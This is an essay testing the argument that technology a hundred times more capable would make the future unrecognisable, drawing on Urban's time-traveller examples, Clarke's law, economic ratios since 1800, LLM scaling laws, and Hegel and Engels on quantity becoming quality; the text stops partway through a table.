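# Whether a Hundred-Fold Gain in Technology Makes the Future Unrecognisable

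## The smartphone thought experiment and the argument built on it

The smartphone thought experiment is an informal way of reasoning about how strange the future could be. It imagines giving a working smartphone to someone from the 1800s, such as a schoolteacher from 1820. Her world has no photographs, recorded sound or electric telegraph lines. The glass lights up without a flame. It shows her own face, moving, and then the face of a man two hundred miles away, who answers when she speaks. She has no idea what she is holding, and the nearest word she has for it is probably "magic".

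People mostly tell this story to make a point about us. If two centuries of progress put the phone so far beyond her, then technology a hundred times more capable than ours should leave us just as lost. Call a ratio of 100 between two technologies or societies, on one stated measure such as speed, cost or output, a hundred-fold gap. The claim is that a gap of that size stops being a matter of "more" and becomes a matter of "other". Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as a horse and a train share speed. They differ in kind when one has a property or ability that the other lacks altogether, as a phonograph can play back last night's song and a violin cannot. (The philosopher Mortimer Adler split differences in kind further, according to whether a difference in degree lies underneath.)

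### Urban's visitor from 1750

The blogger Tim Urban (2015) gives a much fuller version in *The AI Revolution*. He imagines taking a time machine to 1750 and bringing a man back to 2015. The man sees cars on a highway, meets people who were across the ocean that morning, watches a match being played a thousand miles away and hears a performance from fifty years ago. He then sees a phone, which Urban calls a "magical wizard rectangle", with a camera, video calls and a map that marks the holder's position with a blue dot. All this happens before he learns about the internet, the space station or nuclear weapons. Urban thinks "surprised" would be too weak a word for the man's reaction, and that he might actually die.

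Urban turns that guess into a unit, the Die Progress Unit (DPU), which is the amount of progress a visitor has to skip for the shock to kill him. He then imagines other people taking the same kind of trip, and bases his case for acceleration on five such journeys.

| Visitor from | Taken to | Years skipped | Does the shock kill him, in Urban's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fire and language | 12,000 BC | Over 100,000 | Yes |
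| 24,000 BC | 12,000 BC | 12,000 | No, he shrugs |
| 12,000 BC | 1750 | About 12,000, as Urban rounds it | Likely |
| 1500 | 1750 | 250 | No |
| 1750 | 2015 | 265 | Quite possibly |

A DPU took more than 100,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, about 12,000 years in the farming era, and a couple of hundred years in the industrial era. Urban also told the story in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In that version, George Washington makes the trip from 1750, and Leonardo da Vinci travels from 1500 to 1750 and survives. The reporter described the unit as not entirely tongue-in-cheek.

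Even if the deaths are not taken literally, the DPU measures a reaction that Urban imagines each visitor having. A worse problem is that if the DPU is by definition whatever amount of progress produces the shock, it cannot also show that large gains in technology produce shock. Showing that would require measuring technology separately and checking whether the shock keeps pace with it.

Still, the ordering is hard to dispute, because travel and communication changed far more between 1750 and 2015 than between 1500 and 1750. Urban's man from 1500 is a more interesting case than the ones who die. He would have to revise his picture of the world's geography and learn some startling physics, but the carts, ships and letters of 1750 would not shock him, and his daily life would change little.

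Urban projects the pattern forward using the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, states that each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, supplies the methods for the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. Urban cites Kurzweil's estimates that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only twenty years at the pace of 2000, that the same amount occurred again between 2000 and 2014, and that it would occur once more by 2021. Kurzweil also expects the twenty-first century to bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. If Kurzweil is right, Urban reasons, the next DPU might take only a couple of decades. The world of 2030 could then shock us as much as 2015 shocked the man from 1750, and by 2050 we might barely recognise the world.

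The 2021 date has passed, but there is no way to tell whether Kurzweil was right about it, because the figures come without a measure of "progress". In the second part of his Wait But Why essay (2015), Urban gives the main reply to the claim that progress accelerates, which is that each advance in machine intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, and this would cancel the speed-up.

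### Clarke's third law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's third law, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", appears in nearly every telling of stories like these. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* traces it to a letter in *Science* of 19 January 1968. Clarke added it in a footnote when he revised his book *Profiles of the Future* in 1973. The letter, partly reprinted by the blog Why Evolution Is True (2014), is about UFOs, so the law's first printed use put modern people in the schoolteacher's position, looking at machines that someone else might have made.

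The idea is much older than Clarke's wording. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* finds it in Roger Bacon's thirteenth-century remark that uneducated people mistake many secrets of art and nature for magic, and in Mark Twain's 1889 novel about a nineteenth-century engineer who passes for a wizard at King Arthur's court.

Clarke's law describes how the schoolteacher feels very well, but it is a weak premise about the future because it doesn't define "sufficiently" advanced. A corollary by Barry Gehm, which SF Encyclopedia also records, holds that any technology you can tell from magic is insufficiently advanced. This is the contrapositive of Clarke's law, so the two are logically equivalent, and it makes plain why no device could ever refute him. If someone showed him a machine that nobody mistakes for magic, he could answer that it isn't advanced enough yet. The law therefore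 can't establish that future machines will look like magic to us unless we already know that the gap ahead is large enough.

### The argument in four steps

Put Urban's visitor, Kurzweil's curve and Clarke's law together and the argument comes out roughly like this:

1. Technology has gained by a large factor since 1800.
2. The result baffles a visitor from 1800.
3. Coming technology may exceed ours by a similar factor.
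4. So the future will baffle us.

The argument shifts from "may" to "will" between its earlier and later steps. Urban is inconsistent on the same point. In the first part of his essay, he writes that we should logically predict enormous change from history. In the second, he asks only that readers be humble enough to admit that a change as inconceivable as the one between a hunter-gatherer's world and ours is possible. This weaker claim is very hard to reject, but it isn't much of a forecast. The stronger claim needs every step of the argument to hold, and the reasoning could fail in four places.

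The size of a technological gain depends on what is measured. Kurzweil, in a comparison that Urban repeats, says that his phone is a millionth the size and a millionth the price of the computer he used at MIT forty years earlier, and a thousand times more powerful. Measured by computing power per dollar, the gain is a billion-fold. A factor is even harder to calculate for the schoolteacher, because there was no electronic computer in 1820 to compare the phone with. When Urban turns to machine intelligence, he writes of something "100 or 1,000 or 1 billion times smarter than we are" and concludes that it would have near-total command over matter. Because he draws the same conclusion across a ten-million-fold range, it probably doesn't depend on the number.

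Even if the factor is large and the visitor is baffled, the size of the factor may not be what baffled her. Urban gives a smaller example, the film *Back to the Future*, in which a teenager goes from 1985 to 1955. Urban lists what confuses him: how new television is, what a soda costs, how little anyone cares for shrill electric guitar, and the slang. Only the televisions have much to do with technical progress. An obvious rival explanation for the visitor's reaction to the phone is that it can do things no object in 1820 could do at all, such as repeat a dead man's voice. She would then be baffled by new abilities rather than by a very large increase in an old one. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the future. If size alone baffles people, every hundred-fold gain should do so, but if new abilities are the cause, a hundred-fold gain that brings none should not.

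One unfamiliar object also doesn't make the whole world unfamiliar. Urban at least shows his visitor from 1750 much more than one gadget, but he chooses only things that didn't exist then. He leaves out weddings, bakeries and family quarrels over wills, which the man would recognise. Even on Urban's tour, the man watches sport and listens to music, and he knows what those are for. He can now watch players a thousand miles away and hear musicians who may be dead, which is new to him.

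We seem better placed to make sense of the future than the schoolteacher is to make sense of our present. She meets two centuries of change in an afternoon, while we meet change one year at a time. We also expect machines to surprise us, which someone in 1820 had less reason to do. The University of Warwick page describes science-fiction plots in which humans recognise alien devices as devices despite having no idea how they work. A character in *Stargate SG-1* says that not knowing how a trick is done doesn't make it magic.

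But the smartphone story makes the gap look too small if Urban is right about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. On Wait But Why, he compares our position with respect to such a system to that of a chimp who can become familiar with a skyscraper but will never grasp that anyone built it. The schoolteacher, by contrast, has the same sort of brain as the person who hands her the phone. We can't use her case to judge whether Urban is right, because it involves no difference in intelligence.

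### Three senses of "unrecognisable"

"Baffle" and "unrecognisable" are both vague words. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) summarises Kurzweil's forecast as change that will make human life unrecognisable to us. What would we be unable to do if that happened?

A future could be unrecognisable in at least three senses. It is unforeseeable if people could not have predicted it. It is inexplicable if nobody could explain it to a visitor from the past using ideas the visitor has or could soon learn. It is unnavigable if the visitor could not manage daily life in it, even after time to learn. Neither Urban nor Clarke draws these distinctions, which are new to this report.

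Both of them do use the words in ways that fit it. Clarke, in a passage that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces, wrote that "the real future is not logically foreseeable". He wrote this straight after quoting an old prediction of fast chariots without animals, flying machines and machines for walking on the sea bed, all of which had come true. His point was that the prediction had been an act of faith, not logic. But somebody did make it, so a good imagination can foresee things that careful extrapolation can't. Urban moves between two of the senses within a page. He argues that we could never comprehend what a superintelligent machine does even if it tried to explain, which makes it inexplicable. He then concludes that there is no way to know what it will do or how that will affect us, which makes it unforeseeable. This second claim needs its own argument, because many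 people who can't follow how a surgeon works can still predict fairly reliably that the operation will remove the patient's appendix.

The DPU measures shock, which is none of the three. A man can faint at the sight of something he had read about for years and his host had explained to him, and still be using it by the end of the week.

The smartphone could be unrecognisable in one sense but not in others. Plausibly, nobody in 1820 could have predicted the whole bundle of functions, though someone might have predicted some of them. It would not follow that the schoolteacher couldn't understand or use a smartphone. A patient guide could explain it to her part by part. She can read, and even small children use smartphones with very little instruction.

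She might well fail to understand the physics of the chip, even after months of lessons. Most owners don't understand it either, yet they use their phones to order dinner every night. The phone can therefore be easy to use even if its physics is inexplicable to the user, or close to it.

The schoolteacher could also understand a future society and still be unable to take part in it. In one such town, paying the rent, seeing a doctor and boarding a bus might all require an account on a phone, and opening the account might require a birth record from the last hundred years. She would understand the rule at once, because her own time has passports and parish registers, and a pessimistic clerk in 1820 could have predicted something similar. But she has no birth record recent enough to open an account, so she couldn't board the bus however long she studied the phone.

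## What "a hundred times more capable" measures

The phone in the schoolteacher's hand does arithmetic about a trillion times faster than anyone she knew, and it carries a message across the Atlantic in a second instead of five weeks. Yet the person who gave it to her eats perhaps 50% more than people did in 1800 and sleeps about as long. These comparisons all cover the same two centuries, so "a hundred times more capable" means very little unless we say what has increased a hundredfold.

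### Ratios since 1800

World output is the obvious first measure, because it covers everything people make and sell. HumanProgress, a website about long-run living standards, puts it at $1.2 trillion in 1820, in 2011 dollars adjusted for local prices. GlobeChart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita*, a page on a data-aggregator site, gives world output per person as $1,102 in 1820 and $15,200 in 2020. With 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, total output was about $119 trillion, so by this measure the world has already had a roughly hundred-fold gain since 1820. But the population grew more than sevenfold in that time, so output per person rose only about 14 times.

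The figures for 1820 are uncertain. The Maddison Project, a group of economic historians who estimate past incomes, warns in a note on Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* that no official statistics before 1900 fully cover output, and that scholars often infer it from wages and the size of towns. But even if the ratio of 14 were wrong by a third in either direction, the true ratio would still be between about nine and nineteen, far from the ratios for light and computing.

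William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, worked out the price of light partly by experiment. Tim Harford's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, for the BBC, describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood, then a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the glow of each with a light meter. Pricing a fixed amount of light let him compare a log with a light bulb. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports his results as the hours of work needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more light than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. Buying that much light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800 and 0.00012 hours, less than half a second, in 1992, which is a 45,000-fold drop.

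Other figures for the same fall differ but don't conflict. Sichel (2017), in *The Price of Nails since 1700*, cites Nordhaus for a fall of about 3,400-fold between 1800 and 1992. This number is smaller because it measures the price of light relative to other goods, not to wages, and an hour's wage also bought far more of everything else by 1992. *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) reports a similar result for Britain, where light in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price. Harford's own figure is 500,000-fold, but he starts from the wood fire.

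Computing has the largest ratios. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, defines one unit of computer power as that of a person working by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds. He estimates that computer power rose 2.05 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. The price of a calculation fell 7.1 trillion-fold relative to other prices and 73 trillion-fold relative to wages.

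Nearly all of that came after the Second World War. Before it, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times faster than a clerk with a pencil. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan, winning four rounds out of five. The gains have continued since his data end, although *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the fall in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s.

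The evidence for the rest of the table is rougher. The historian James Riley estimated world life expectancy in 1800 at about 29 years, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. Vaclav Smil's histories of energy imply that people used about 20 gigajoules each in 1800, mostly from wood and other plant matter, and the figure today is around 80. Robert Fogel, an economic historian, put the British diet of 1800 at about 2,200 calories a day per person. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now puts Britain's food supply at about 3,400, though that includes food that is thrown away.

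Nobody in 1800 kept useful records of how long people slept. The best substitute may be a 2015 study by Gandhi Yetish and colleagues, who fitted sleep monitors to adults in three pre-industrial societies in Tanzania, Namibia and Bolivia. These adults slept 5.7 to 7.1 hours a night, no more than people in rich countries do. The speeds in the table are round numbers for a mail coach, a jet airliner and an Atlantic crossing under sail.

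| Measure | Around 1800 | Recent | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a calculation, relative to other prices | About $500 per million units (1850) | Six hundred-billionths of a dollar (2006) | 7 trillion | Nordhaus |
| Time for a message to cross the Atlantic | About 5 weeks | About 1 second | 3 million | Round numbers |
| Work needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light | 5.4 hours | 0.00012 hours (1992) | 45,000 | HumanProgress, from Nordhaus |
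| World output | $1.2 trillion (1820) | $119 trillion (2020) | 100 | HumanProgress; GlobeChart times population |
| Speed of ordinary long-distance travel | 9 mph | 550 mph | 60 | Round numbers |
| World output per person | $1,102 (1820) | $15,200 (2020) | 14 | GlobeChart |
| Energy use per person | 20 gigajoules a year | 80 gigajoules a year | 4 | Smil; current estimates |
| Life expectancy at birth, world | 29 years | 73 years | 2.5 | Riley; United Nations |
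| Food per person, Britain | 2,200 calories a day | 3,400 calories a day | 1.5 | Fogel; Food and Agriculture Organization |
| Sleep | Probably 6 to 7 hours | About 7 hours | About 1 | Yetish and colleagues, as a stand-in for 1800 |

Even within a row, the ratio depends on what is compared. The fastest that people have ever travelled is about 24,800 miles an hour, on Apollo 10's return from the Moon. Comparing that with a racehorse at 40 miles an hour raises the travel ratio from 60 to about 600. The message ratio falls from three million to a few hundred for a short official message from Paris to Lille, because by 1800 the French government had towers with movable arms that relayed signals between those cities within minutes in clear weather.

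Only world output and travel speed have increased by anywhere near a hundred-fold. Computing, messages and light have improved far more, and everything that happens inside a human body has improved far less. A smartphone is a computer with a lit screen that sends messages, so using it to represent two centuries of progress means choosing the three largest gains in the table.

A trillion is a hundred to the sixth power, so if the phone's computing power is what baffles the schoolteacher, she is looking across six successive gaps of a hundred-fold each. We can't infer from her bafflement what a single one would do. World output would be a fairer test, since that gap is about a hundred-fold, but much of it comes from population growth.

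### Why "how many times richer" has several answers

Combining all the rows into one number, instead of choosing one, raises what economists call the index-number problem. When they calculate real income, they need prices to add up bread and light, and prices change along with the technology.

Take a village that buys only bread and evenings of bright light.

| Year | Loaves bought | Price of a loaf | Evenings of light bought | Price of an evening |
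|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 100 | 1 coin | 1 | 10 coins |
| Today | 200 | 1 coin | 1,000 | 0.01 coins |

The village is 93 times richer at 1800 prices and 2.1 times richer at today's prices. At 1800 prices, the old basket is worth 100 + 10 = 110 coins and the new one 200 + 10,000 = 10,200. At today's prices, the old basket is worth 100.01 coins and the new one 200 + 10 = 210.

Both sums are correct. In 1800 an evening of light cost as much as ten loaves, so a thousand evenings would have cost ten thousand loaves. Today an evening of light costs a hundredth of a loaf, so a thousand evenings cost ten loaves and hardly affect the total. Economists often compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two answers. That's a reasonable convention, but here it gives 14, and nothing in the village has grown fourteen-fold.

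Now suppose today's villagers also buy one phone, for 50 coins. We can still calculate the gain at today's prices, which make the village 2.6 times richer. We can't do so at 1800 prices, because the phone had no price in 1800. The standard fix is to use a reservation price, one just high enough that nobody would have bought a phone. If we guess 1,000 coins, the village is 102 times richer, and if we guess a million, it is about 9,200 times richer. We can't check either guess, because there was no market for phones in 1800. A lone phone would have had no network and nobody to ring, so it might have fetched only what a collector of curiosities would pay.

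Real measurements have the same problem. Nordhaus had to change the tasks in his computing index, from addition on the early machines to suites of complex programs on the later ones. He points out that today's mix of tasks was impossible a century ago, so an index built on it would have fallen even faster than his. The modern test suites also don't weight tasks by how much anyone needs them. One suite he uses includes quantum chromodynamics, the physics of what holds atomic nuclei together, which he doubts families use their computers for.

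In *Slouching Towards Utopia?* (1997), the economist Bradford DeLong took ordinary household goods from the 1895 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, then the largest mail-order firm in the United States, and calculated how long an average worker had to work to pay for each one in 1895 and in 1997.

| Item | Hours of work, 1895 | Hours of work, 1997 | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-speed bicycle | 260 | 7.2 | 36 |
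| Cushioned office chair | 24 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Cane rocking chair | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Steinway piano | 2,400 | 1,107.6 | 2.2 |
| Sterling silver teaspoon | 26 | 34 | 0.8 |

Americans were 36 times richer in 1997 when measured in bicycles, but slightly poorer when measured in teaspoons. DeLong adds that they were no better off when measured in butlers, since an hour of a butler's time cost about an hour of an average worker's wages in both years. The average gain across all goods made in both years was about eightfold.

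The measured gain depends on what we say a good is for. The price of a piano has roughly halved, but if people want to hear piano music at home, a portable stereo and a CD provided that in 1997 for about ten hours' work, a 240-fold gain. DeLong grants that live and recorded music differ in kind, and he leaves open how much that should reduce the figure. Nordhaus used the same method for light, pricing the service rather than the device. This method works only when somebody could already buy the service in the earlier year.

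Often no single number can express how much richer one person is than another who lived in a different era. Nathan Rothschild was the richest man in the world when he died in 1836. Kay (2014), in *Hard work and talent combine for sporting and business success*, notes that a Forbes list "adjusted for inflation" ranks him second among the richest people who ever lived. He died of blood poisoning from an abscess, despite having the best doctors in Europe. DeLong (1998), in *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?*, estimates that less than $10 of antibiotics and fifteen minutes of a nurse's time would have cured him. Somebody today who has $10 and lives near a clinic is far poorer than Rothschild when wealth is measured in gold, but when it is measured in antibiotics, the ratio of their wealth to his is undefined, because he could not have bought any and the denominator is zero.

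The usual statistics leave out the benefit of new kinds of goods. Official figures put output per American worker in 1867 at $7,500 in 1998 dollars. DeLong explains that readers who see this figure picture a poor person in 1998, who could still buy some antibiotics, a bus ticket and, every few years, a television. The worker of 1867 could buy only things that existed in 1867.

Attempts to correct for new goods give very different results. At the official growth rate of 1.6% a year, output per worker doubles every 44 years, so it doubled three times between the Civil War and 1998, an eightfold gain. A commission that reviewed the US price index in the 1990s concluded that the statistics understated growth by about one percentage point a year. DeLong applies that correction to the whole period and gets five doublings, a 32-fold gain. DeLong also reports that Nordhaus estimated real wages grew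 between 21-fold and 182-fold over about a century. Both ends of that range are serious estimates for the same country and century, and a hundred-fold gain falls between them.

DeLong thinks the most plausible answer may be that modern growth is off the scale. He imagines going back to 1890 with twelve times the average income, enough for a fifteen-room house and at least three live-in servants. He says he would be unhappy with the swap, and that without modern medicine he would have died of pneumonia as a child. He is right that no 1890 income, however large, could buy penicillin. But his conclusion is about particular goods, and it doesn't carry over to people who still spend their money on food, clothing and rent. DeLong says new inventions have raised their living standards much less.

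If "a hundred times more capable" in the smartphone argument refers only to goods that exist in both periods, it has a definite value for each good, but the value for bicycles differs from the value for teaspoons. If it also includes goods that one of the periods lacks, the number depends on a guess about what people would have paid for them. For the future, we would have to guess the prices of things that nobody has invented yet.

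### How long a hundred-fold rise takes

Once we settle on a measure, the waiting time is simple arithmetic. Something that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^t times larger after t years. Setting that equal to 100 and solving for t gives

t = ln 100 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 100 is about 4.6. At 2% growth a year, a hundred-fold rise takes about 233 years. At 10% it takes 48, and at 30% it takes 18.

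World output rose about a hundred-fold between 1820 and 2020, or 2.3% a year. Output per person grew at about 1.3% a year, and at that pace a hundred-fold rise from 1820 would take some 350 years, until around 2170. Computing has improved much faster. Nordhaus finds that the cost of computation fell at a continuous rate of about 61% a year from 1995 to 2006. At that rate, a hundred-fold fall takes about seven and a half years (the natural log of 100, about 4.6, divided by 0.61).

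So between 1998 and 2006, people saw a hundred-fold gain in computing between buying one family computer and replacing it. They noticed the gain, though many complained that the new machine took just as long to start up. It did not make 2006 look like another world to someone who remembered 1998.

Forecasts of rapid change therefore depend heavily on which growth rate the forecaster uses. A hundred-fold rise in twenty years requires average growth of about 26% a year. That would be slow for computing in the later decades Nordhaus covers, but more than ten times the average growth rate of world output since 1820. A writer who applies computing's growth rate to world output is assuming that the economy will start to grow as fast as computing has, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

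### A hundred times the input

A hundred-fold gain in a technology's inputs may produce much less than a hundred-fold gain in its results. This report has so far treated the two as a single gain.

Nails are a good example because they have changed so little. A blacksmith in the mid-1700s took about a minute to make one by hand. Today, by Sichel's estimate, one worker can mind four machines that each make 350 a minute, which is 1,400 times the blacksmith's output. Relative to other goods, the price of nails fell much less, by a factor of about 15 from the mid-1700s to the mid-1900s. Metal, machines and transport still cost money however quickly a nail is made, and other goods were becoming cheaper too. Modern wire nails are also worse in one respect, with about half the holding power of the older kinds.

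The gain in nail-making is therefore 1,400-fold measured by labour and 15-fold measured by price, but modern nails grip less well. The gain still mattered a great deal, because nails were once so valuable that people in the 1700s burned down abandoned buildings to recover them. In 1810 nails made up about 0.4% of American output, which Sichel compares to the share that households now spend on computers. But somebody from 1750 would immediately know how to use a modern nail.

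In computing, mathematicians can often say exactly how results depend on inputs. For example, they can often calculate how much larger a problem a computer could solve in an hour if it were 100 times faster.

A machine 100 times faster can handle larger problems in the same time, but how much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Looking for one name in an unsorted parish register takes work proportional to the number of names, so the faster machine can search a register 100 times as long. Comparing every name with every other name, to find possible relatives, takes work proportional to the square of the number of names. For that task, the machine can handle a register only 10 times as long, because 10 squared is 100.

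Some problems grow much faster than that. Imagine a lock with a row of on-off switches and only one setting that opens it. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to try. Since 100 lies between 2^6 and 2^7, if a machine can try every setting of 40 switches in an hour, one a hundred times faster can handle only 46 in the same time. The two-trillion-fold rise in computer power that Nordhaus measured, from pencil and paper to 2006, would add only 40 switches.

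| How the work grows | Example | Gain from 100 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | Finding one name in an unsorted register | 100 times larger |
| With the square of size | Comparing every pair of names | 10 times larger |
| Doubles with each added element | Trying every setting of a lock | Fewer than 7 extra switches |

A better method can move a problem from one row to another. Sorting a register before looking for duplicate names avoids comparing every pair, and with a long register this can save more time than using a machine a hundred times faster. Hardware speed therefore doesn't reflect some of the largest gains. For many problems of the lock type, though, nobody knows a method that avoids the doubling in every case, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

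AI researchers have measured a relation of this sort for language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which charts how a model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computing power. This error, called the loss, is high when a model gives low probability to the word that comes next. They found a power law in which the loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05. Since 100^−0.05 is about 0.79, a hundred-fold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about a fifth.

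Later work changed that result in an important way. Kaplan's team had concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it to make the model larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size that had used about the same computing power. They also fitted a curve in which the loss never falls below a certain floor, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. On their curve, a hundred-fold increase in computing power, split well between model and text, removes about half of the loss above that floor.

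"A fifth of the error" and "half of the avoidable error" both describe the effect of a hundred-fold increase in computing power, though they suggest very different amounts of progress. Neither figure measures what the model can do afterwards. Loss is an average over every word in a text, and most words are easy to predict. A small fall in the average could come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from getting right the few words that depend on following a proof. Both curves also cover only the computing power used to train models to predict text. Developers have since found large gains from training models further by trial and error and from letting them work longer on each answer.

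## When a difference in degree counts as a difference in kind

Nails became about 15 times cheaper without becoming a different kind of thing, whereas gains in computing gave people a pocket device that can play back a dead man's voice. Philosophers have several accounts of when a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, and they disagree about whether abrupt changes occur in nature at all.

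### Hegel's nodal line

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the most influential account in the 1810s. In *Science of Logic*, he holds that everything that exists has a "measure", a range of amounts within which it stays the same kind of thing. A rich man can make many small payments and still be rich, but if he keeps paying, he eventually empties his purse and is no longer rich.

Hegel adds that once a thing passes the edge of its range, a new quality appears with a range of its own, and so on up the scale. He calls this series a nodal line because the changes sit along it like knots on a string. Water, the standard example, stays liquid as it warms from 10°C to 90°C but turns to steam at 100°C. Hibben (1902), in *Hegel's Logic*, describes the amount as a variable and the quality as a constant until the amount reaches the limit and the quality changes too.

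Hegel holds that the change at the limit is a leap. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes a passage in which he denies that cooling water hardens little by little. Hegel thinks people explain nothing when they point out that a change was gradual, because a long series of slightly colder samples of water still contains no ice. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, explains on Hegel's behalf that each portion of water in a boiling kettle changes instantly, and that the kettle takes minutes to boil dry because the portions change one after another.

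McTaggart nevertheless thinks Hegel's whole treatment of measure is invalid. Hegel wanted to derive it by pure reasoning from an earlier result about quantity, which McTaggart takes to be that things we count together share a quality, as ten eggs are all eggs. McTaggart thinks Hegel's argument for that result fails. Even a better argument wouldn't be enough, because the nodal line concerns how much of a quality, such as heat, each thing has, and Hegel gives no reason for moving from shared qualities to amounts of a quality. Ruschig (2001), in *Logic and chemistry in Hegel's philosophy*, also faults the derivation, finding that Hegel's steps make sense only if the reader supplies the chemistry of the day, such as the densities of alloys and the amounts of acid that neutralise a base. If McTaggart and Ruschig are right, Hegel generalised from cases in which amounts turn into new qualities without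 proving that they must, so the theory's support depends on those cases.

### Engels's general law

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, was willing to base the theory on cases. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he complains that Hegel forced laws of thought onto nature, and he proposes to derive the same laws from nature and history. The first law he lists is the transformation of quantity into quality.

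In *Anti-Dühring*, Engels defended the idea that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind. Eugen Dühring, a Berlin philosopher, had found it comical that a sum of money should become capital merely by growing. Engels replied with Marx's figures. A worker spends eight hours a day producing the value of his wages and four more producing a surplus for his employer. An owner with two workers therefore collects eight hours of surplus, enough to live as well as one of them. To live twice as well and reinvest as much as he spends, he needs eight workers, and Marx doesn't count him as a capitalist until he has about that many.

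Marx's arithmetic is right, but the eighth worker adds four hours of surplus, just as every other worker does. He puts the threshold at eight because of how well he thinks a capitalist lives, whereas water at normal pressure boils at 100°C whatever anyone thinks.

Engels's chemical example has a similar weakness. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms at a time to formic acid gives a series of different acids, which he offers as new qualities produced by simple addition. By his figures, they boil at 100, 118, 140, 162 and 175°C. Someone who knew the first four boiling points could guess the fifth fairly well, and Engels says in *Dialectics of Nature* that chemists can predict the boiling points of undiscovered members of such a series. An acid that fits the trend this closely seems to differ from the one before it more in degree than in kind.

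The main objection to Engels's law is that anyone can find examples after the event. Once something new turns up, they can look for a quantity that rose beforehand and call the point of change a threshold. If a quantity rises and nothing new appears, they can still say the threshold lies further up, so no case ever counts against the law. Clarke's third law had the same fault. Engels's law also gives no way to work out where a threshold lies. Even water doesn't have to change abruptly. Under more than about 218 times normal air pressure, it thins out gradually from liquid to vapour as it heats, without boiling.

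Engels answers some of these objections. He holds that the threshold differs from case to case but is exact in each, and must be found by experiment. In his view, most physical constants, such as boiling points, are names for these thresholds. Against Dühring, he says that Marx never deduced capital from the law, and that the minimum sum is evidence for the law. He also claims a successful prediction. Dmitri Mendeleev noticed a gap in his table of elements and described the missing element, which chemists found a few years later and named gallium. Engels credits Mendeleev with unconsciously applying Hegel's law.

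Engels's answer to Dühring is fair to Marx, but it means the law that quantity turns into quality is no use for forecasting. If the facts have to come first, we can't use the law to predict whether technology a hundred times more capable than ours will cross a threshold. Mendeleev needed his periodic table to predict gallium's density, because the law alone would not have given him a number.

Engels also mixes up two claims. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he writes that qualitative changes "can only occur" through adding or removing matter or energy. The smartphone argument depends on the converse, that adding enough of something will produce a qualitative change. The converse doesn't follow, because many increases could produce nothing new even if nothing new ever appeared without an increase. Engels's own claim isn't quite true either. The two mirror-image forms of the molecule carvone have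 the same atoms and the same energy, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

### Darwin and the gap between minds

Around the time Engels was collecting examples of leaps, Charles Darwin argued that no leap separates the human mind from those of the higher animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that the difference, great as it is, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet animals of every grade in between fill it. Darwin allowed that abilities such as self-consciousness and abstraction might belong to humans alone, but suggested that, if so, they may be by-products of other highly developed faculties and of a long use of language.

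Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, who study human and animal thinking, argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations, though they accept that human brains evolved from those of earlier apes. In one test of this ability, an animal sees two identical shapes, then chooses between another pair of identical shapes and a pair that doesn't match. The animal has to match "same" with "same", because the correct pair uses a new shape. Baboons can do this with sixteen shapes in each display, but they get worse as the number falls. Penn and colleagues conclude that the baboons are reacting to how varied the display looks, which doesn't require any idea of sameness.

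Later evidence weakens their case. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, then passed the relational test with just two shapes in each pair.

The disagreement is also narrower than the title *Darwin's mistake* suggests. Penn and colleagues describe a discontinuity in the degree to which animals can approximate human reasoning, and Darwin allowed that new abilities might come from the growth of old ones. Penn's group and Darwin could nearly agree if a difference in kind can rest on a difference in degree.

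### Adler's scheme

In his 1967 book on what separates humans from other animals, Adler built a classification around the possibility that a difference in degree can count as a difference in kind. He restates it with everyday examples in *Intellect* (2020 reprint). *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), written at the RAND Corporation, sets it out more formally.

| Adler's term | Meaning | How to test for it | Example |
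|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in degree | Both things have a property and one has more of it | Measure the property in each | A long runway and a short one |
| Merely apparent difference in kind | A large difference in degree, with no examples in between to hand | Ask whether something in between is possible | Apes and humans, roughly as Darwin saw them |
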